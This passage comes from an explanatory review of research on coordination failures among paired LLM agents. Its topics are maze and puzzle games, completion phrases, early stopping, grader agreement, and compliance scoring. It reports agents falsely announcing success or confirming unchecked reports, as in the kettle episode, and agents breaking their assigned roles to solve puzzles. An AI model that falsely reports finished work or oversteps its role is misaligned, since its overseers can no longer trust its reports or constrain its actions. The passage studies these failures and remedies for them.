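Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their results show that changing the protocol can make a large difference to one model. But they tested most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 runs each, and the models differed widely under the original protocol. Claude Opus 4.5's tendency to wait also suggests that the best protocol for one model may not suit another.

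### Why two copies struggle to choose roles

When a task needs one agent to lead and the other to follow, two copies of one model can fail to coordinate because they make the same choice, even if each could work out what the other will do.

Suppose two cars meet at a passage wide enough for one. Each independently decides to go with probability *p* and otherwise waits. Exactly one goes with probability

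2*p*(1 − *p*)

If two drivers each go with probability *p*, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one goes is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 0.5, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.18 if both drivers are bold (*p* = 0.9) or both are cautious (*p* = 0.1). Two copies of a model with the same strong preference will usually block each other or both wait.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, point to a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. The researchers used small games to find where language models have trouble with zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without prior arrangement or training together.

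In one game, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, choosing their moves simultaneously. The middle of the tunnel has room for only one agent. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in all 50 games, and copies of GPT-5.2 in 49. The agents can try again after blocking each other, so they do not have to choose the right roles the first time.

In a second game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 point for each turn. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games, and their average score of about −150 indicates that these failures were collapses. Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. The average score rose to −16, so the collapses apparently stopped, but the failure rate rose to 30%. The researchers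 report that the agents now waited for each other to step onto the bridge.

#### Agreeing on what a signal means

Copies can also fail to agree on a convention when their roles are already clear. In the Cat & Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall and show Bob the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

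"Light on" could mean either animal, and nothing in the game favours one meaning. If the players use the same convention with probability *p*, signalling scores an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75.

Models often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that the choice was arbitrary but still made one, reasoning that "light on" usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is a natural warning of a dog.

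When Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves, the problem got worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of its games as Alice, but now did so in only about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the signal to identify the animal. A possible reason is that Alice sees only one animal per game and can always find an argument that "light on" is the natural signal for it. The model expected its copy to share its convention, but that convention changed with the animal it saw.

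Gemini 3 Pro did better with a copy of itself because it consistently used "light on" for the cat, but the same habit caused failures with other models. Newer models and those that reasoned more were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Repeated play gives agents a chance to settle on an arbitrary convention, which can be worth doing over many rounds even though it is a gamble in a single game. In a ten-round version with different labels, always choosing the safe option earns 50 points. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. When the researchers added their warning against arbitrary conventions, the agents played safe in every round, so both averages fell to about 50.

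Agents in the collaborative maze can choose roles more easily, because they can talk and one of them always speaks first. The first speaker could offer to propose every move while its partner checks, or suggest that they alternate. Without agreed roles, both may try to lead, like the claude-sonnet-4 agents that set off separately, or both may follow, as in an agreement loop.

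## Completion signals: stopping too early, too late or on one agent's word

After two agents have settled who leads and agreed on their moves, they still have to recognise when they have finished. In the maze game, either agent can end the dialogue by sending the completion phrase, "ACTI!". The program that relays the messages stops when it finds that string, so the other agent gets no chance to respond.

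In the prompt, Davidson and colleagues told the agents to say "ACTI!" after reaching the goal, but not that saying it would end the dialogue. An agent might therefore write it as a suggestion for its partner to accept or reject.

Letting one agent end the game also allows a small chance of error on each turn to add up. Suppose the speaker has a 2% chance each turn of wrongly concluding that the pair has arrived. Over 20 turns, the chance of an early stop is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the partner had to confirm and caught three-quarters of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 10%, but it would stay at 33% if the partner confirmed everything.

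Other systems detect the end in similar ways. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 software frameworks for building agents. Microsoft's AutoGen includes a rule, "TextMentionTermination", that stops a conversation when a keyword appears. OpenAI's and Anthropic's toolkits stop when the model replies without calling a tool, so an agent that pauses to ask a question could end its own run. Hugging Face's smolagents has the model call a function named "final_answer". All these rules rely on the model's own judgement that it has finished. A limit on turns doesn't depend on that judgement, but the survey calls such a limit a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

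### Four ways the signal can fail

| What happens | Example in the maze | Documented in pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wrongly believes the pair has reached the goal | It miscounts the moves and announces arrival halfway | Yes, for Cohere's command-a |
| An agent says the phrase before its partner has checked | It proposes a route and ends the game in one message | Yes, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Neither agent says the phrase | The pair keeps talking until the cap | Yes, in about 4% of rollouts on the 32 puzzle tasks |
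| An agent mentions the phrase without meaning to stop | It writes "whoever sees us arrive should say ACTI!" | No |

An agent could plausibly mention the string by accident, because the prompt also calls the game "ACTI". An agent that opened with "Let's play ACTI!" would produce the exact string. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report a dialogue that ended this way.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives formal definitions of stopping too early and too late. An agent terminates prematurely if its last output does not meet the task's end requirements:

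¬goalMet(last output, end requirements)

A "termination miss" is the opposite error, in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. Neither definition depends on what a partner knows or has checked. If one agent ends the maze game without consulting the other and the route happens to be right, the run counts as properly finished, so a tally of premature stops can miss it.

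*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates reaching a goal from reporting it in a study of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Across ten models, correct reports came within about one or two steps of the agent first meeting its goal. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. Most false reports were therefore not near misses, such as an agent losing count near the end of its route.

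### Two dialogues that ended too soon

In two of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro failures described earlier, an agent ended the game after doing little. Sun and colleagues print both dialogues.

In the dialogue that ended after only one of the twelve moves the pair needed, the first agent twice asked what its partner could see. The partner ignored the first question and answered the second with only "ACTI!".

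Nothing in the dialogue suggests that the partner thought it had reached the goal, since it never mentioned the goal or described its map. It may have taken "ACTI!" for a command to carry out the agreed move, because the word sounds more like "act" than "finished". If so, the unfamiliar phrase partly caused the mistake. A plain sentence such as "we have reached the goal" would be harder to misunderstand, but agents would be more likely to write it by accident.

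The rules of this version require a proposed answer along with the phrase. The partner gave no answer, but the dialogue still ended. A program that checked for both an answer and the phrase would have caught this mistake.

The other dialogue ended after only two messages. The first agent, which could see the start and the left side of the maze, asked about the goal and the right side. Its partner replied with a combined map, a route that went through a wall on that map, and "ACTI!".

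The map as printed also has the start marker in column 2, although the agent gave the start as (3,3). The agent may have drawn the row incorrectly, so the contradiction alone does not show whether the map or the route was wrong. The first agent could see the start, so it was well placed to notice the problem. It also had plenty of time to ask, since the cap was 100 messages and dialogues on this task averaged 65.9 in one set of runs.

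This agent checked its own answer before stopping, but repeated or introduced an error while checking. In the one-move dialogue, nobody checked anything. A rule requiring the agent to review its answer might have helped in the maze, but in this case the missing step was a review by the partner.

### When a model imagines success

Cohere's command-a and command-r models sometimes output the completion phrase because they had hallucinated a successful outcome. Davidson and colleagues noticed this while reading transcripts, but by then the experiments were too large to repeat with new instructions. Pairs of command-a agents had an average weighted outcome of 0.38 and solved 2% of their mazes, while pairs of command-r agents averaged 0.20 and solved none.

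Davidson and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound on how well the models can collaborate, which is reasonable if a clearer instruction would have prevented the early stops. But knowing when a shared task is finished is part of collaborating, and a model that falsely claims success could do the same under other instructions. Davidson and colleagues do not report how many dialogues ended this way, so it is unclear how much better the models would have done without the early stops.

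### Ending normally is not evidence of success

Of Sun and colleagues' 17,600 same-model rollouts, 94.10% ended when an agent said the completion phrase, 3.94% reached the cap of 50 exchanges, and 1.95% failed because of an error in the connection to the model.

Rollouts that ended with the phrase scored 0.644 on average, and those that reached the cap scored 0.242. The table leaves out the connection errors:

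| | Reached the cap | Score with phrase | Score at cap | Loss compared with solo | Loss without capped rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8.80% | 0.462 | 0.202 | 44.3% | 43.0% |
| Relational | 1.52% | 0.710 | 0.278 | 23.6% | 23.1% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 1.70% | 0.754 | 0.428 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| All tasks | 4.02% | 0.644 | 0.242 | 28.1% | 27.4% |

Rollouts that ended normally, with the phrase, account for about 92% of all the points that pairs failed to earn. They fell short of the perfect score of 1 by 0.356 on average, and there were more than twenty of them for each rollout that reached the cap. A developer who counted every normal ending as a success would wrongly conclude that these pairs succeeded 94% of the time.

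The phrase shows only that one agent decided to stop. It may have done so after a single move, or after a long discussion that led to a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues do not separate these cases, so the 94.10% does not measure how often agents stopped too early.

#### Why the cap does not explain the gap

The turn cap explains little of the gap between single agents and pairs. Capped rollouts scored badly, but they were rare. If every one had scored 0.644, the average over all completed rollouts would have risen by about 0.016, while the average gap was about 0.22. Among the strongest models, the cap hardly mattered. No gpt-5 pair reached it, yet gpt-5 did worse in pairs than alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro pairs reached it in only 0.41% of rollouts.

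Rollouts reached the 50-exchange cap most often when the models were weaker or the task was to find a route. Pairs of gemini-2.5-flash-lite agents reached it in 14.09% of their rollouts, and pairs across all models reached it in 20.8% of maze rollouts. The low scores of capped rollouts therefore partly reflect harder tasks and weaker models. But capped rollouts also scored much lower than others within each family of tasks, and on spatial tasks they had earned only about a fifth of the available points. Sun and colleagues conclude that reaching the cap is a symptom of poor coordination. More time might have let some of these pairs finish, but few seem to have been close to a solution.

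Both maze studies also score late stops more leniently than early ones, because a pair can earn full credit without ever saying the phrase. In ordinary use, an agent that keeps working after finishing its task costs money and may undo its own work. These scores are a poor measure of how serious that problem is.

### One robot reports, the other confirms

Requiring a second agent's agreement does not prevent early stops if that agent agrees without checking. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) describes this failure in a simulated house. A four-legged robot and a humanoid started in different rooms and had to tidy and move objects. Each saw only what it had explored, and only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour or switch things on. They could send each other messages labelled by purpose, such as "STATUS" for a report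 and "CONFIRM" for an acknowledgement.

In several episodes, one agent reported that a phase of the task was complete, the other confirmed, and both stopped planning with work left to do. When the agents ran the same episodes without messages, they finished the remaining goals. The second agent's confirmation should have guarded against stopping early, but the agents apparently took it as permission to stop.

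Messages lowered the success rate overall. These are the results for pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, including versions in which sending a message used up one of the agent's actions and versions in which it was free:

| Messages | Tasks fully completed | Goals completed | Same action chosen by both agents | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costly, used sparingly | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
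| Costly, encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Free, used sparingly | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Agents that planned at the same time without exchanging messages almost always chose the same action on the same object. Messages nearly eliminated this duplication. But the duplicated work may have offered some protection, because a mistaken belief that the partner had finished a job could not spread without messages.

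When messages were costly and agents sent few of them, pairs completed almost as many individual goals as silent pairs but far fewer whole tasks. Early stopping would produce this pattern, since it leaves the last few goals undone. But it does not explain all the results. With free messages, the share of goals completed also fell sharply, and Claude 3.5 Haiku pairs lost about as much on individual goals as on whole tasks. Mistral Large pairs lost only 5 percentage points in tasks completed.

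Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give no count of early stops and attribute most of the damage to invented information. In the costly, sparing condition, 66% of the objects and places that agents named in their messages were things neither agent had seen. They also excluded 20 of the 100 episodes because at least one pair with messages never reached a recognised ending, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst late stops. The reported success rates don't fit the remaining 80 episodes, because no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 70.6%, but all five rates fit a total of 51. All three models are also much weaker than current ones.

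#### A kettle that nobody had moved

One dialogue shows how a false report can persist even when both agents have evidence against it. The agents had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put everything on a chair in the dining room. The robot immediately and falsely reported that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid reported at the same step that it could not find the kettle. At the next step, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle was in place, and the robot said it didn't know where the kettle was.

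The humanoid then corrected the robot, saying the kettle had already been moved, and the robot accepted this. The agents gave up on the lamp and the backpack and eventually claimed to have put the kettle on the chair. They completed none of the goals, while a silent pair completed 83% of them.

This episode ran until its time budget ran out, but the agents ended its first phase too early because of a false report, and every later step depended on that report. The "CONFIRM" label recorded only that the humanoid agreed, not whether it had looked in the entryway.

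Status reports can also help when they are accurate. In another episode, the robot asked the humanoid not to move a toy pineapple and some toy food to a shelf until they were side by side. It then told the humanoid when to continue. That pair completed every goal, while a silent pair completed a third of them.

### How earlier taxonomies classify bad endings

Researchers had already described both kinds of bad ending in larger systems. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, appeared in 2025. It covers systems in which agents share a coordinating program and a workspace, and it has 14 categories of failure. Cemri, Pan and Stoica, three of the researchers behind it, place an agent's failure to recognise when to stop among problems of system design, and premature stopping among problems of checking. Three categories concern how a task ends:

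| Category | Meaning | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when it should stop | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and wrongly approves it | 9.1% |
| Premature termination | An agent stops before completing the task | 6.2% |

In these systems, failing to stop was about twice as common as stopping too soon. These figures are shares of failures, not of runs, so they cannot be compared directly with the 4% of puzzle-task rollouts that reached the cap. The categories also overlap. For example, the DeepSeek agent that approved a route through a wall both verified its answer incorrectly and stopped too soon.

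Later studies have applied MAST to newer models, but not all of their figures are new evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same percentages as the original MAST study, but presents them as rates for its own agents. The figures match so closely across so many categories that they were probably copied.

Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley labelled 310 runs in which Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B tried to diagnose faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models, and agents often declared success without checking the actual state of the system. Kimi-K2 had particular trouble stopping at the right point, with increases of 46% in premature termination and 43% in failing to recognise when to stop. Because these figures are changes rather than shares, they can't be compared with the original rates. They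 show that one model can make both errors, which suggests that telling it only to stop earlier or only to stop later would not be enough.

Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover communication in more detail. One of them, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), studies agents with private information and includes a failure called "filing with a request outstanding", which it matches to premature termination in MAST. The DeepSeek agent that answered a question about its map with "ACTI!" did much the same thing. The taxonomy treats this failure as common to systems with and without private information, so private information is not its only cause.

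*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies premature consensus, ignored corrections and unsuccessful recovery as separate problems. The kettle dialogue contains all three. The taxonomy comes only from dialogues that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often agents agree too quickly and still get the answer right.

### What a sound joint stop requires

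In the early 1990s, the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a theory of joint commitment that explains what one partner owes the other before stopping. It relies on mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
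2. They mutually believe that both want to achieve it.
3. They stay committed until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

An agent that privately discovers that one of these endings has occurred can stop pursuing the goal, but it still has to let its partner know. It therefore fails to meet its commitment if it knows the pair has arrived and says nothing, or if it leaves without explanation.

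Saying "ACTI!" meets the obligation to tell the partner, but the program ends the dialogue before the partner can accept or reject the claim. Stopping jointly would take at least one more message. The first agent could propose that they have finished, and the program could wait for the second to agree before ending the dialogue.

The theory also allows for more endings than the maze game does. Davidson and colleagues print dialogues in which a pair of gemini-2.5-pro agents and a pair of claude-sonnet-4 agents realised they had made a fatal error. Under the rules, stepping into a wall ends the game, but the prompt provides no phrase for announcing failure. Such a pair can keep talking until the cap or falsely claim success. A separate phrase for giving up would let readers of the transcript distinguish a recognised failure from a timeout or a claim of success.

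Before stopping, agents need evidence that the goal has been reached as well as a mutual belief that it has, because two agents can share a false belief. The robot and the humanoid wrongly agreed that the kettle was in the entryway, and under the theory they could properly have stopped working on that phase.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a requirement on single agents using simulated tools. The agents started from either complete or unfinished work and could stop only if they had evidence to support stopping. In 66 runs that started from unfinished work, none stopped without adequate support, compared with 40 under a program that lacked the requirement. On three types of fault held back for testing, the numbers were 0 and 6 out of 18, and the two methods properly completed about the same number of tasks. The study also counted agents that carried on needlessly after finishing,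 since an agent could avoid stopping too early by never stopping. The paper acknowledges that reducing early stops involves a tradeoff.

Deciding when to stop is harder for a pair because each agent has only part of the evidence. In the small maze used earlier, the two agents see alternate squares along the route. To stop soundly, one agent would list the whole route, each would check the squares on its own map, and both would confirm that the last move ends at (4,4). Sun and colleagues ask for a similar check in the re-derivation clause they added to their prompt. Without such a check, an agent that ends the game alone relies on its partner's earlier reports for two or three of the five squares between the start and the goal.

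## Following the rules, and judging it from a transcript

An agent that says "ACTI!" before the pair has reached the goal breaks one of the maze game's rules. Pairs can break the other rules too, and no program stops them during the dialogue, so anyone who wants to know about violations has to look for them in the transcript. Some are much easier to find than others:

| Violation | What an agent might write | Does the transcript reveal it? |
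|---|---|---|
| Moving without consent | "I'm moving down now" | Often, but many replies could pass as consent |
| Making several moves at once | "Agreed: right, down, right" | Yes, but it looks much like agreeing on a plan |
| Moving diagonally or jumping over a square | "From (1,1), let's go to (2,2)" | Yes, if the agents give coordinates |
| Stepping into a wall | "Down looks clear" | Only to a reader who has the full maze |
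| Keeping separate positions | "You're at (2,1) and I'm at (1,2)" | Only if an agent mentions it |

Separate positions are the hardest to detect because they can also arise by accident. If one agent miscounts the moves and both give only directions, their messages may look just like those of a pair that agrees on its position.

Agreeing on several moves in one message is also hard to judge. Whether it breaks the rules depends on whether the agents then treat the marker as having moved one square or three, and their next messages may not make this clear. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead did better than those that decided step by step, so a strict reader could penalise a habit associated with success.

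Moves into walls are also hard to score for compliance. Agents may not move through walls, but the rules also allow for the possibility by ending the game if they step into one. The two grok-3 agents that agreed to enter a wall were trying to follow the rules but had misunderstood each other's coordinates. Counting such mistakes as disobedience would make the compliance score another test of map reading.

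None of the maze studies reports how often pairs broke each rule. The closest figures come from Sun and colleagues, who sorted 700 descriptions of failures into clusters. The largest cluster, "moved without confirming layout", had 109 descriptions (16%), and "ignored blocked cells in path" had 30 (4%). But these are shares of failures across many tasks, and an agent can move without confirming the layout even when its partner has fully agreed to the move. MAST's category for disobeying the task specification doesn't separate one rule from another either.

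### Did the agents that split up break a rule?

A verdict can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, as it does for the claude-sonnet-4 agents that explored separately. Each agent moved to a square that was open on its own map, and the second asked the first whether its new square was safe.

Neither agent moved diagonally or into a wall, and each took one action in its turn. The only rule they might have broken was the one about consent. Davidson and colleagues write that both agents must agree on a move before it is executed, but they told the agents in the prompt only that an action counts as executed "once both agents agree". Taken literally, this wording makes agreement sufficient for a move but not necessary, so an agent could conclude that it was free to act alone.

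Other parts of the prompt count against that reading. The prompt describes the game as collaborative and asks the agents to coordinate their movements, and both maps mark the same current position. But two agents with separate markers could also coordinate from a shared starting point.

Davidson and colleagues call the behaviour "not necessarily incorrect" because the instructions could be considered underspecified. They add that splitting up has no practical benefit in this game.

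The scoring program marked the run as a failure, and the agents did fail to reach the goal together, but this is weak evidence that the model ignores rules. A fair tally would put the run in a separate category for conduct that the instructions left open. To test whether the agents break rules, an experimenter could tell them that they share one marker and that it moves only after both agree. If they still split up, they would clearly be breaking a rule.

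### How the grader tells a suggestion from a move

The grader, gpt-4.1, labels a turn "move" if both agents agreed to a move and "consider" if they did not. It also notes whether the entry belongs to one agent or both.

Agents talk most efficiently when they accept one move and propose the next in the same message, but these messages are among the hardest to label because the format allows only one label per turn. Suppose agent A proposes (1,2), which the grader should label "consider". If B accepts and suggests (2,2) next, the grader could leave out (2,2) for now or wrongly record it as a second move. The wrong entry would do little harm if A then accepted (2,2), but it would add a false step to the route if A objected.

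Real dialogues can be less clear than this. After o3 proposed moving down, gpt-4.1-mini proposed the same move and asked, "Agree?", so it was still waiting for an answer although both had proposed the same move. In a dialogue between two copies of gpt-5, the first agent suggested moving right if two nearby squares were both open. Its partner reported that one of them was a wall, agreed to move right anyway, and asked for confirmation "to execute the move". Under the rules, the partner's agreement should already have triggered the move.

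These ambiguities often don't affect the score, because the program checks the order in which the pair reached the squares, not the exact turn. They matter more for compliance, because whether an agent moved without consent depends on when its partner agreed.

The grader also has no label for a move made without consent. It may record such a move as a suggestion, or as an agreed move if the partner carries on from the new square. In one dialogue between copies of claude-opus-4.1, an agent announced "Moving down to (0,3) now!", and "Moving up to (0,2) now!" followed soon afterwards. The second move had consent, because the other agent had just suggested going back to that square. Whether the first move had consent depends on what the agents had said earlier.

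As Davidson and colleagues describe it, the scoring also does not penalise a pair for agreeing to several moves at once. The grader can list more than one square per turn, and a legal route earns full marks regardless of how the pair agreed on it.

The later studies depend even less on consent. One agent can submit the answer in the tasks of Sun and colleagues, and the last speaker's choice is final in the maze game used by Shi and colleagues. These outcomes are much easier to score, but they cannot show whether agents would follow a rule that requires consent.

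### How far graders agree

To test the grader, Davidson and colleagues took up to 20 successful and 20 failed runs from each of 15 models working in same-model pairs, 485 runs in all. They had gpt-4.1 grade each run three times and compared its original verdicts with those of o3 and gemini-2.5-flash. They did the same with a sample of solo runs.

In the table, kappa measures agreement on success, and the intraclass correlation measures agreement on the weighted outcome. Both equal 1 when the gradings match perfectly. A run is disputed if the three gradings don't all agree on whether it succeeded.

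| Runs | Gradings compared | Intraclass correlation | Kappa | Successes disputed | Failures disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | gpt-4.1, three times | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% | 1% |
| Solo | Three different models | 0.88 | 0.91 | 9% | 3% |
| Pairs | gpt-4.1, three times | 0.89 | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| Pairs | Three different models | 0.84 | 0.77 | 29% | 5% |

Dialogues were harder to grade consistently than solo answers, which is unsurprising because a solo agent submits its route as a list. Consistency differed more between successes and failures. When three models graded the pairs, they disputed 29% of the runs that gpt-4.1 had marked as successes and only 5% of those it had marked as failures.

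A likely reason is that a grading mistake can more easily turn a success into a failure than the reverse. If a grader misses one move in a perfect route, the route has a gap and the run is scored as a failure. A run that ends in a wall is still scored as a failure if the grader misses a move. The same mistake may barely change the weighted outcome. The average difference between gpt-4.1's weighted scores and the majority's was only about 0.01.

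A run counts as disputed if even one grader dissents, and the dissenter may be wrong, so the 29% is not an error rate. But the disputes make success rates less certain for strong pairs than for weak ones. If the same proportions held for every model, graders would dispute about 22% of runs by a pair that solved 70% of its mazes, and about 7% of runs by a pair that solved 10%.

Davidson and colleagues report no statistically significant noise in the grading and no unfair bias towards particular models. Their appendix, however, contains some evidence of noise. When different models graded the pairs, the majority's verdicts on success differed significantly from gpt-4.1's. The effect was too small to threaten the main finding that pairs do worse than single agents, but it is a reason to distrust small differences in success rates.

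Good agreement on the route is also weak evidence about compliance. All three graders had the same instructions and the same two labels, so they could agree perfectly on where a pair went without judging whether both agents consented. The four experts in the study by Sun and colleagues judged only the four stages of checking, so their judgments don't cover consent either.

#### Correct runs marked as failures

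Some of the disputes involved the gpt-5 runs that the scoring program had wrongly marked as failures because it did not recognise squares written like "r1c2". In the example Davidson and colleagues print, the first agent explained the notation and its partner adopted it.

The prompt set no format for coordinates, so the agents had broken no rule. They had even agreed on a notation before using it, which many weaker pairs neglected to do. Recognising the new format would correct this error. The claude-sonnet-4 run is harder to correct, because someone first has to decide whether the agents were allowed to split up.

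### Why success and compliance need separate scores

A success rate cannot show whether agents respect limits on what they may do alone. A pair could reach the goal even if one agent announced every move without giving its partner a say, and a pair that followed every rule could still end in failure.

Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, measured the two separately. They used a logic puzzle about the people, colours, pets and drinks in four houses, and divided the clues among three agents:

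- **Agent A** knew which things went together, such as Alice and the red house.
- **Agent B** knew about neighbouring houses, such as that the green house is immediately to the right of the blue one.
- **Agent C** knew what to rule out, such as that David does not live in the first house.

A language model acting as planner chose which agent to consult and what to ask about, and a shared record listed the remaining possibilities. The agents did not message each other. Each agent was supposed to rule out a possibility only if its own clues justified it.

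After each run, a program replayed the agents' actions and checked each one against the clues that the agent had:

compliance rate = (actions checked − violations) / actions checked

For example, agent C has the clue that the fish does not live in the yellow house, which turns out to be the fourth. C can therefore rule out a fish in the fourth house. If agent B did so without C's clue, B would be right about the puzzle but would have violated its role.

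| Agents | Puzzle solved? | Compliance rate | Unsupported eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in ordinary language | Yes | 0.89 | 4 |
| Language models, clues in a logic-programming style | Yes | 0.81 | 12 |
| Logic programs | No | 1.00 | 0 |

The teams that solved the puzzle did so after breaking their roles, while the team that kept to its roles got stuck. When the clues were in ordinary language, agent B committed all the violations. Osama and colleagues suggest that the language models' success may have depended partly on these unjustified eliminations. If so, a benchmark that counted only solved puzzles would reward agents for breaking the rules it was meant to test.

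However, agents can solve this puzzle without breaking their roles, because every step follows from one agent's clues, the shared record and the fact that no two houses share a value. Osama and colleagues report that the logic programs reached the right answer once the planner had extra checks on its plans. The unsupported eliminations may therefore have made up for a planner that asked the wrong questions.

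The evidence is limited because the comparison shows one run per setting on one puzzle, and the paper does not name the language model. It also counts ruling out something already ruled out as a violation, although this is harmless. The study is better evidence that success and compliance can diverge than of how often they do. Its method would suit the maze game, where a program can determine exactly what each agent could see and could check every claim about a square against that agent's map.

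A larger study found a similar mismatch between results and conduct. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* built its error categories from failed debates but also applied them to 500 debates that had reached the right answer. The agents ran on open-weight models, including LLaMA-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Without access to the outcomes, the labelling model found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

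Some errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Reasoning errors, for example, appeared in 35% of both. Others were much more common in failures. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Most of these faults in how agents debated don't break an explicit rule, but they show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the agents reached it properly.

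#### Scoring rule-following in dialogue games

The clembench benchmark separates the two kinds of score by having a program enforce the rules during play. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 14 text games. In Taboo, for instance, one agent describes a word without using it or certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. The program, called the game master, checks every message. A clue must begin with "CLUE:", and a guess must begin with "GUESS:" and contain a single word.

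The benchmark reports two measures, which *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) defines. "Played" is the percentage of games that the program did not have to abort, and "Quality" is how well the model did in the games it played. The overall result, called the clemscore, combines their averages:

clemscore = (Played × Quality) / 100

A model that finishes half its games with a Quality of 80 gets a clemscore of 40, and so does a model that finishes 80% of its games with a Quality of 50. The combined score doesn't distinguish a good player that often breaks the format from a mediocre one that usually follows it, so the separate figures are more informative.

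People who played four of the games followed the format every time (a Played score of 100%) and averaged 86.93 on Quality. The best model on the leaderboard in July 2025, o3-mini, scored 82.23 on Quality in the same games. Stronger models have appeared since, and the leaderboard changes as its maintainers add them.

More recent results show how much breaking the format can lower a weak model's score. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (August 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, had a Played score of 28.57% and a Quality of 41.70 before further training, so its clemscore was only 11.91. If it had followed the format in every game and played equally well, its clemscore would have been 41.70. That estimate may be too high, because Quality leaves out any game the model never managed to play, and those games may have been harder.

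Played is still a narrow measure of compliance. A program can check whether a message begins with "CLUE:" more easily than it can check whether "sounds good, let's keep going" gives consent to a particular move. Scoring the agreement rule as reliably would require a fixed way to accept a move in the maze game, and the agents would then no longer work out for themselves how to agree.

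## Changes that reduce the failures

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Sun and colleagues added four clauses to the prompt, one for each of their stages of checking, and reran the puzzle tasks with same-model pairs.

### Four clauses in the prompt

In shortened form, the clauses ask agents to do the following:

1. Give a source for every value, count or position: either "from my view" or the turn in which the partner stated it. Mark any other claim as assumed and keep it out of the final answer.
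2. In the second message, ask the partner one specific question before making claims about things the partner may know better. If the partner can't answer, treat the matter as unknown.
3. Before proposing a final answer, write out the facts from both views and what follows from them. The partner should reject a proposal that lacks this summary.
4. Before either agent says "ACTI!", the other must show that it has worked through the answer again, for example by retracing the path. A bare "I agree" does not count.

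The fourth clause forbids what one DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent did when it proposed a route through a wall and ended the game in the same message. But the clauses are instructions that the program does not enforce. The program still stops at the completion phrase even if no agent has retraced the path, and an agent can still write "from my view" before describing a wall it has invented.

With all four clauses, pairs recovered about 38% of the gap between their score and a solo agent's. Sun and colleagues then removed one clause at a time. The table shows the percentage of the gap that pairs recovered, with the 95% margin of error:

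| Clauses in the prompt | Spatial | Relational | Constraint satisfaction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27 ± 12 | 41 ± 38 | 53 ± 32 | 38 ± 14 |
| Without sources | 37 ± 16 | −2 ± 25 | 46 ± 35 | 28 ± 15 |
| Without the question | 12 ± 26 | 18 ± 21 | 28 ± 21 | 18 ± 13 |
| Without the combined view | 30 ± 10 | 28 ± 37 | 55 ± 22 | 36 ± 14 |
| Without recomputing | 2 ± 13 | 3 ± 38 | 29 ± 26 | 10 ± 13 |

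The clauses helped least on spatial tasks, where pairs lose the most.

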